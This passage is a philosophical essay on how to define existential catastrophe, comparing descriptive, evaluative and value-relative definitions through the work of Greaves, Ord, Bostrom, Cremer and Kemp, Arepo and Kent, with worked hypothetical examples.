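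Greaves nevertheless rejects the best-possible-future reading, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, particles could, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, form living people again, so on this reading humanity's potential would never fall. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of collapse would also leave the best possible future intact, although such a dictatorship is the kind of event the definition should include.

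We could rule out the flukes by ignoring extremely unlikely futures. *No easy eutopia* defines a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If we measured potential this way, Omar could be 99 per cent sure of extinction and still think humanity had all its potential, because the best 0.01 per cent of outcomes lie within the 1 per cent in which people survive. He would think the potential was gone only if he put the chance of survival below one in 10,000. But the dictatorship would still not destroy humanity's potential, because its 1 per cent chance of collapse is also well above one in 10,000.

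Greaves also rejects defining potential as what humanity would achieve if it acted as well as it can. Many catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, worry people because humanity probably won't act well, and this definition leaves out those possibilities. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, in which case we may as well say "expected value".

The expected-value reading may be the most useful one for deciding which events to prevent, but it hides the difference between Ruth's two possible views, because the future scores −100 on both. If she thinks humanity will probably waste a magnificent future, she has something to regret about extinction and a good reason to try to improve the odds instead. She has neither if she thinks there is no good future to waste.

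The difference also affects how Bostrom's and Ord's definitions compare. Greaves treats them as essentially equivalent, because if extinction always destroys humanity's potential, Ord had no need to mention it separately. But for someone who thinks every future would be bad, extinction doesn't destroy that potential. That person could deny that extinction is an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition but not on Bostrom's, which lists premature extinction separately.

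For a fatalist, two of the readings are the same. If nothing anyone does can change whether humanity survives, acting as well as possible won't raise the chance of survival, though it might make the remaining years better. Omar can admire a world in which everyone cooperates to stop the asteroid, but he thinks the asteroid would hit that world too.

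## Should the definition use value words, and whose values should fill them?

Ruth, who thinks humanity's future would be bad, gets absurd results from the expected-value test. But she can easily apply the definition of existential catastrophe as premature extinction, because it doesn't require her to judge whether anything is good or bad. Greaves calls such a definition "purely descriptive" and considers whether existential catastrophe should have one.

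The choice between a descriptive and an evaluative definition affects what people with different values disagree about. Suppose some members of a gardening club like dandelions and others don't. If the rules ban dandelions, everyone knows which plants have to go, but the members argue about whether the rule is a good one. If the rules ban weeds, everyone supports the rule, but the members argue about whether dandelions are weeds. Similarly, with a descriptive definition, people can agree about which events are existential catastrophes while disagreeing about how bad they are, or whether they are bad at all. With an evaluative definition, they agree that existential catastrophes are very bad but disagree about which events count. Greaves thinks neither kind of definition is clearly better for discussion between people with different values.

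But agreeing that existential catastrophes are very bad may not achieve much. If a government promised to prevent them, using a descriptive definition, Ruth would have doubts about the promise straight away. With an evaluative definition, she might vote for the promise and then oppose most of what the government did to keep it.

There are at least four ways to deal with the disagreement:

- Leave value words out of the definition.
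- Use a value word and let it refer to whatever is really valuable, even if nobody yet knows what that is.
- Let the value word refer to the values of a particular person or group.
- Study catastrophes separately from the question of how bad they would be.

### Leaving value words out

People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, but Greaves points out that it doesn't follow that the definition must mention badness. Doctors study cancer because it harms people, but they define it by how cells grow and spread. *Premature extinction* works in much the same way. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could cause our extinction, acknowledges the wider meaning of "existential risk" but uses the term only for scenarios related to extinction. Someone who dreads extinction could write such a review with someone who wants it, since both can estimate how many people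 would survive a nuclear winter.

But this definition leaves out a permanent world dictatorship, which many people who accept extinction would still want to prevent. We could add a description of the dictatorship in neutral terms. Greaves discusses this general method of starting with an evaluative definition and replacing its value words with a description that we believe fits the important cases.

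Greaves illustrates the method with the word "permanent". In the example, a powerful sadist creates more people this century than we would expect to live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could be as great as the loss from extinction, so this would be an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition. But the case is unrealistic, and the events that worry people in practice would make the whole future worse. We could focus the definition on those events by requiring the loss to be permanent.

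Anyone can apply the word "permanent", whatever their values, but not everyone would agree to add it to the definition. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering would find it strange for the definition to exclude the worst torture in history because it ended in 2200. Greaves acknowledges that the method relies on the beliefs of whoever writes the description, and that people with other beliefs may see a bigger gap between the old definition and the new one.

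A recent classification shows how much a description can cover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three outcomes that they count as existential catastrophes: human extinction, civilisation's permanent loss of the capacities it needs, and people's permanent loss of meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. These outcomes can overlap, but a large, healthy and prosperous population could also be permanently powerless. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but the same outcomes could have other causes.

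Extinction is the easiest of the three to describe. It has happened when no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. To classify extinction as existential, Sienicki and Sienicki also assume that it would end humanity's prospects. They say that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification. Which successors would preserve them depends partly on what people value about humanity.

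Civilisation's capacities are harder to describe. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numerical threshold for collapse. Whoever applies their scheme chooses which functions matter and how much recovery is enough. Recovery needn't bring back today's institutions or technology, as long as people have what they need for a "viable" future. Suppose the survivors of a war live in peaceful farming villages and can never again build a hospital or a telescope. Two people could agree about every detail of village life and still disagree about whether this future is viable.

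The third outcome requires the most judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human influence with a number from 0 to 1, but they say the scale is not calibrated. They also acknowledge that applying the idea takes "normative judgments" about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests are represented. If a tenth of humanity made all the decisions and nobody else could ever have a say, humans would still be directing civilisation. Whether humanity had lost meaningful influence would depend on how much the other nine tenths mattered.

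So the classification still requires value choices, but it matters whether people make them when writing the definition or when applying it. A council needs values to set a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, but a police officer can enforce it without sharing them. If the law only banned driving "too fast", the officer would have to make a value judgement about every car. *Extinction* is like the numerical limit, while *meaningful influence* is more like "too fast". We could make the third outcome easier to apply by asking, for example, whether a majority of adults can remove the government, but people would disagree about whether that was the right test.

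### Whatever is really valuable

A definition can also use a value word without saying what is valuable. People in 1850 could try to eat a healthy diet even though they had mistaken ideas about nutrition. When scientists discovered vitamins, "healthy" didn't need a new meaning. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential works similarly, because it leaves open what the best future would be. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion involving everyone, to work out what to aim for.

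This approach has the advantage of allowing for moral mistakes. A list of everything valuable written three hundred years ago would probably have contained serious errors, and ours may too. It also lets people with different values disagree directly. If Ruth says extinction would destroy nothing of value and Ord says it would destroy nearly everything of value, they can't both be right.

However, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that nobody can apply Ord's definition without specifying it further. We have to know what humanity's potential is to identify the threats to it, but Ord wants to leave this question until after humanity has dealt with those threats. Anyone estimating the risk would also have to decide how large a loss of potential must be, and how likely it must be to last, before it counts.

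Cremer and Kemp also doubt that humanity can make itself safe without choosing between values. They mention Bostrom's argument that worldwide surveillance and preventive policing may be necessary if future technologies make it easy for individuals to devastate civilisation. Some people would see such a system as the way to safety, while others would see it as the start of a permanent dictatorship. Similarly, someone who hopes technology will free us from the limits of human biology may see slower technological progress as a threat, while someone else may see faster progress as the threat.

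One could reply that some futures are bad on almost any view, just as a doctor can treat pneumonia without a complete theory of health. Cremer and Kemp find this reasonable up to a point. They suggest that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter and that most people would probably agree humanity should avoid extinction, but they think people disagree much more about which other futures are worth protecting.

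This reply doesn't help with someone who accepts extinction, because they dispute the case that is supposed to be easy. They could also point out that people in the Long Reflection might conclude that humanity should end. If it is a real inquiry, nobody should rule out that answer in advance. A defender of Ord could agree and still want to prevent extinction before then, since the reflection requires living people. But keeping humanity going also leaves terrible futures possible, so people who think those futures are likely would not regard it as a neutral way to postpone the decision.

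### The speaker's values, or humanity's

We could instead let each person apply the definition using their own values. An event would then be an existential catastrophe *for someone* if it destroyed most of what they valued about humanity's future. People ordinarily talk about threats this way. When Maxwell spoke of a threat to the North Korean regime, listeners understood whose loss it would be. Ruth could say, without first proving that her values were correct, that a permanent expansion of factory farming would be an existential catastrophe for her and that painless extinction would not.

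In the online essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) makes a similar point about "suffering catastrophes", the outcomes that s-risks threaten. A universe full of happy people who occasionally feel a little sad about their ancestors could contain so many of these sad moments that someone who gave enough weight to suffering would count them together as a catastrophe. Arepo recommends that writers either state the values they are using or name a specific scenario, such as the systematic oppression of animals.

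If people don't state their values, they may talk past each other. Suppose Ruth's colleague Nadia expects humanity's future to be good. Ruth and Nadia agree about the chances of three events this century, and they think that at most one of the three will happen:

| Event | Probability | Existential catastrophe for Nadia? | Existential catastrophe for Ruth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 6% | Yes | No |
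| Permanent world dictatorship | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent expansion of factory farming | 20% | No | Yes |

Nadia will say that the existential risk this century is 9 per cent, and Ruth will say 23 per cent. Anyone listening would assume they had different evidence, although they agree about the probability of every outcome. They could also disagree about the facts but happen to arrive at the same total, and then perhaps nobody would notice the disagreement.

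A version of this confusion already occurs. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship, so the chance of extinction alone must be lower.

Ruth and Nadia could avoid the confusion by publishing the table instead of the totals, but they would still disagree about what to do. The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreements in belief from disagreements in attitude. Two friends planning dinner together may agree on the facts about every restaurant in town and still disagree about where to eat, because one wants to hear music and the other doesn't. Ruth and Nadia would have the same kind of disagreement if they had to share a research budget. Adding "for me" to each claim would make the disagreement clear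 but would not settle it.

The definition could instead use the values of the party at risk, rather than the speaker's. Ruth could then agree that extinction would be an existential catastrophe for humanity, just as an exile can agree that a revolution would be one for the regime. But humanity has no single set of values, unlike a regime with leaders whose wishes are fairly clear. Coleman and colleagues surveyed Americans and Chinese people, and about seven in ten said that extinction would be bad. If a majority is enough to speak for humanity, extinction counts as an existential catastrophe for as long as most people hold that view.

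### Whose values does the field use now?

Cremer and Kemp think that research on existential risk already relies on one group's values. They call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and describe it as a combination of three views:

- Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable for humans to develop into beings with much longer, richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism holds that we should make the total amount of well-being as large as possible, which can mean creating as many happy people as possible.
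- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the very distant future.

Their argument starts from the fact that Bostrom's definition, Ord's definition and the expected-value definition all concern the loss of future value or potential, not the suffering and death of people alive now. To apply any of them, a researcher needs a view about which futures are valuable. The leading writers mostly have similar views, so those views determine which events the field studies and which policies it recommends. A researcher with different values can use the same definition but will often reach different conclusions.

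Bostrom's values are explicit. He counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology. They doubt that many people would regard both as worst-case outcomes.

Ord's definition mentions no particular kind of future, but Cremer and Kemp think he brings in the same values when he applies it. The last chapter of *The Precipice* presents settling space as part of humanity's potential, and the book counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp find no explanation of why a good future would require farming. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because its values are visible and so easier for readers to disagree with.

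Cremer and Kemp also present evidence that these values are unusual. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, so total utilitarians must be even rarer. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. This evidence is fairly weak, because a survey of members leaves out people who would agree with the association but haven't joined it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people accept transhumanist ideas.

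They accept that an unusual view can be true, but they object that relying on a single one is risky and undemocratic when the decisions affect everyone. The field has influence, since a report by the UN Secretary-General has discussed existential risks and a British prime minister has cited Ord. Billionaires have provided much of its funding.

Arepo makes some of the same criticisms despite strongly supporting one of the values in question, that more happy lives make the world better. Suppose everyone came to reject that view and saw no reason to fill the universe with happy people. Humanity might then live contentedly on Earth until the Sun died. Arepo points out that this change of mind would be an existential catastrophe in the standard terminology, and calls that "needlessly biasing". People who disagree with total utilitarianism would have trouble discussing their view in these terms,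 because persuading everyone of it would be a catastrophe by definition.

One of Arepo's readers objected to the words "humanity" and "future people" because they leave out other animals. Another quoted Ord's reason for focusing on humans in reply, and pointed out that Ord counts what humans do to other animals as part of the value of human actions. The first reader answered that many people never see this explanation, and compared "humanity" to "mankind", a word that was supposed to include women. The explanation shows that Ord's theory isn't biased against animals, but the first reader may still be right about the effect of the word "humanity".

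The field's outlook may also put off potential colleagues. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests that this partly explains the split between researchers who study existential risks from AI and those who study its present harms, some of whom find worldviews such as longtermism objectionable or irrelevant.

### Separating the catastrophes from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four:

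- *Extinction ethics* asks how good or bad human extinction would be.
- *Existential ethics* asks which forms of society are good or bad, now and in the distant future.
- The study of *catastrophic risks* asks what could cause global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- The study of *extinction risks* asks what could cause human extinction, and how likely that is.

The first two are mainly philosophical, while the other two are better suited to scientific methods. An epidemiologist could estimate the chance that a disease would kill everyone without waiting for philosophers to decide whether extinction would be worse than a permanent dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp say that risk analysis will always be partly value-laden, but that researchers can make it more objective by defining terms precisely, stating their assumptions and separating out the ethics where possible.

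Cremer announced an earlier version of the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement. In the comments, one reader complained that the paper often asserted its case instead of arguing for it and ignored the answers that defenders of the criticised approach had already given. The reader also objected to the suggestion that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not mind a future without industry, saying that 48.6 per cent of people in such a future might die as infants or children. Another reader replied that this future was "morally tenable under some moral codes but not others", which was the paper's point.

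People who value freedom and equality also mind when children die, so the reader has a good objection to that example. But high child mortality doesn't show that a future without industry would be nearly as bad as extinction. To compare the two, we would have to decide how much it matters whether future people exist at all, and Cremer and Kemp want to discuss that sort of question separately.

Deciding what to do about the risks is a harder problem. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) shows where values enter such a decision. Kent asked how unlikely a catastrophe has to be before scientists may run an experiment that could conceivably cause it. Some people had worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a chain reaction and consume the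 Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. One group also argued from astronomical evidence that the chance over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, a level of risk they described as safe.

Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population, then about six billion:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

So the evidence from astronomy showed only that the expected death toll was no more than 120. Kent thought nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. British guidelines on nuclear waste capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. An equally strict policy would require the yearly chance of killing everyone to be well below one in a million billion (10¹⁵).

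The physicists could estimate the chance of a disaster without deciding how bad it would be, but they needed values to decide what chance was low enough to call safe. Kent considers the objection that these limits assume that preserving human lives is "in some sense a primary value", although people care about many other things and often take risks for pleasure. Kent replies that this value is more widely shared and more strongly held than most. Policymakers would need a fairly firm consensus on any other basis before using it, and Kent saw no sign of one.

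This reply should satisfy many people who accept extinction, because most of them still object to killing. They would disagree with Kent's next step, which is to count the lives of future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a hundred years and humanity lasts for another billion years, 10¹⁷ people will live. That is ten million times as many as are alive now, so the limit becomes ten million times stricter, at 1 in 10²² per year. Kent asks whether the loss of these lives would fall on the people who would never exist or on the people alive now, who would have no successors. Kent answers that it would fall on both, but concedes that both ideas raise difficulties.

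The calculation supports the case for separating the science from the ethics. People who disagree about extinction can accept the same probability estimate and the same limit based on present lives, and see that their disagreement changes the final limit by a factor of ten million. If the physicists had reported only that the "existential risk" was acceptable, readers could not have told how much of that conclusion depended on the physicists' values.

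Cremer and Kemp want surveys, citizens' assemblies and a more varied group of researchers to give the public a large say in where to set such limits. They argue that diverse groups make better decisions and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill them. But a vote would settle which policy to follow without showing whether extinction would be bad.

Greaves recommends a similar division of work but keeps an evaluative definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, and one possible reason is that scientists often avoid value words. Greaves replies that philosophers can use "existential catastrophe" as an evaluative term to identify the events that seem worst, and scientists can then study those events in more neutral terms. Cremer and Kemp propose something close to this, since they expect existential ethics to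 help define what the field now calls existential risk. Greaves disagrees with them more about who should decide which events are worst.

### A voluntary and painless end

Suppose that over the next two centuries, everyone comes to prefer a life without children, and nobody pressures anyone else. Machines look after the last generation, who are happy with their choice. The last person dies peacefully at ninety-eight, and no successors replace humanity.

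If an existential catastrophe is defined as premature extinction, this case counts as one, because humanity could have lasted much longer. Ruth and Nadia can agree about that and still argue about whether the extinction is bad. Sienicki and Sienicki's classification also includes this case, given their assumption about humanity's prospects, although humans influence their own future until the end.

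The answer is less clear if the definition refers to what is really valuable. If future lives would have been good and their absence is a loss, the ending destroys almost everything valuable about humanity's future. The ending is nearly the same as the painless extinction that Greaves uses as a benchmark, except that nobody dies early. If Benatar is right that coming into existence is always a harm, the ending prevents much harm and destroys nothing of value.

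Ord makes an exception for an extinction that comes after humanity has fulfilled its potential, so it might also matter why people stopped having children. Their extinction would be an existential catastrophe if they were following a fashion, but not if they had thought about the question for centuries and correctly concluded that humanity had done everything worth doing. The births and deaths could be exactly the same in both cases, and the people involved might not know which case was theirs.

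If the definition depends on the speaker's values, the ending is an existential catastrophe for Nadia but not for Ruth. Using humanity's values instead raises the question of when to measure them. Most people today would regret the ending, but everyone alive when it happened would have chosen it. It seems presumptuous to insist that they suffered a catastrophe because their ancestors would have disapproved. But if someone had secretly put a drug in the water that removed the desire for children, we would not want to judge the ending by the changed preferences. A definition based on humanity's values would therefore need to take into account how people came to hold them.

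The case also shows that democratic approval doesn't settle whether an event is a catastrophe under a value-based definition. A citizens' assembly would have approved the ending unanimously. But someone who thinks that future happy lives have great value could accept that nobody had the right to stop it and still call it the worst thing that ever happened.

Under Cremer and Kemp's proposal, demographers could estimate how likely birth rates are to fall to zero and stay there, while philosophers discussed whether this would be bad. The demographers' work would come under "extinction risks", although "risk" suggests that the outcome would be bad from somebody's point of view. "Probability of extinction" would be more neutral. But if the demographers applied to a fund that also paid for pandemic research, the fund would have to decide how much an extinction that everyone wanted mattered compared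 with one that nobody wanted.
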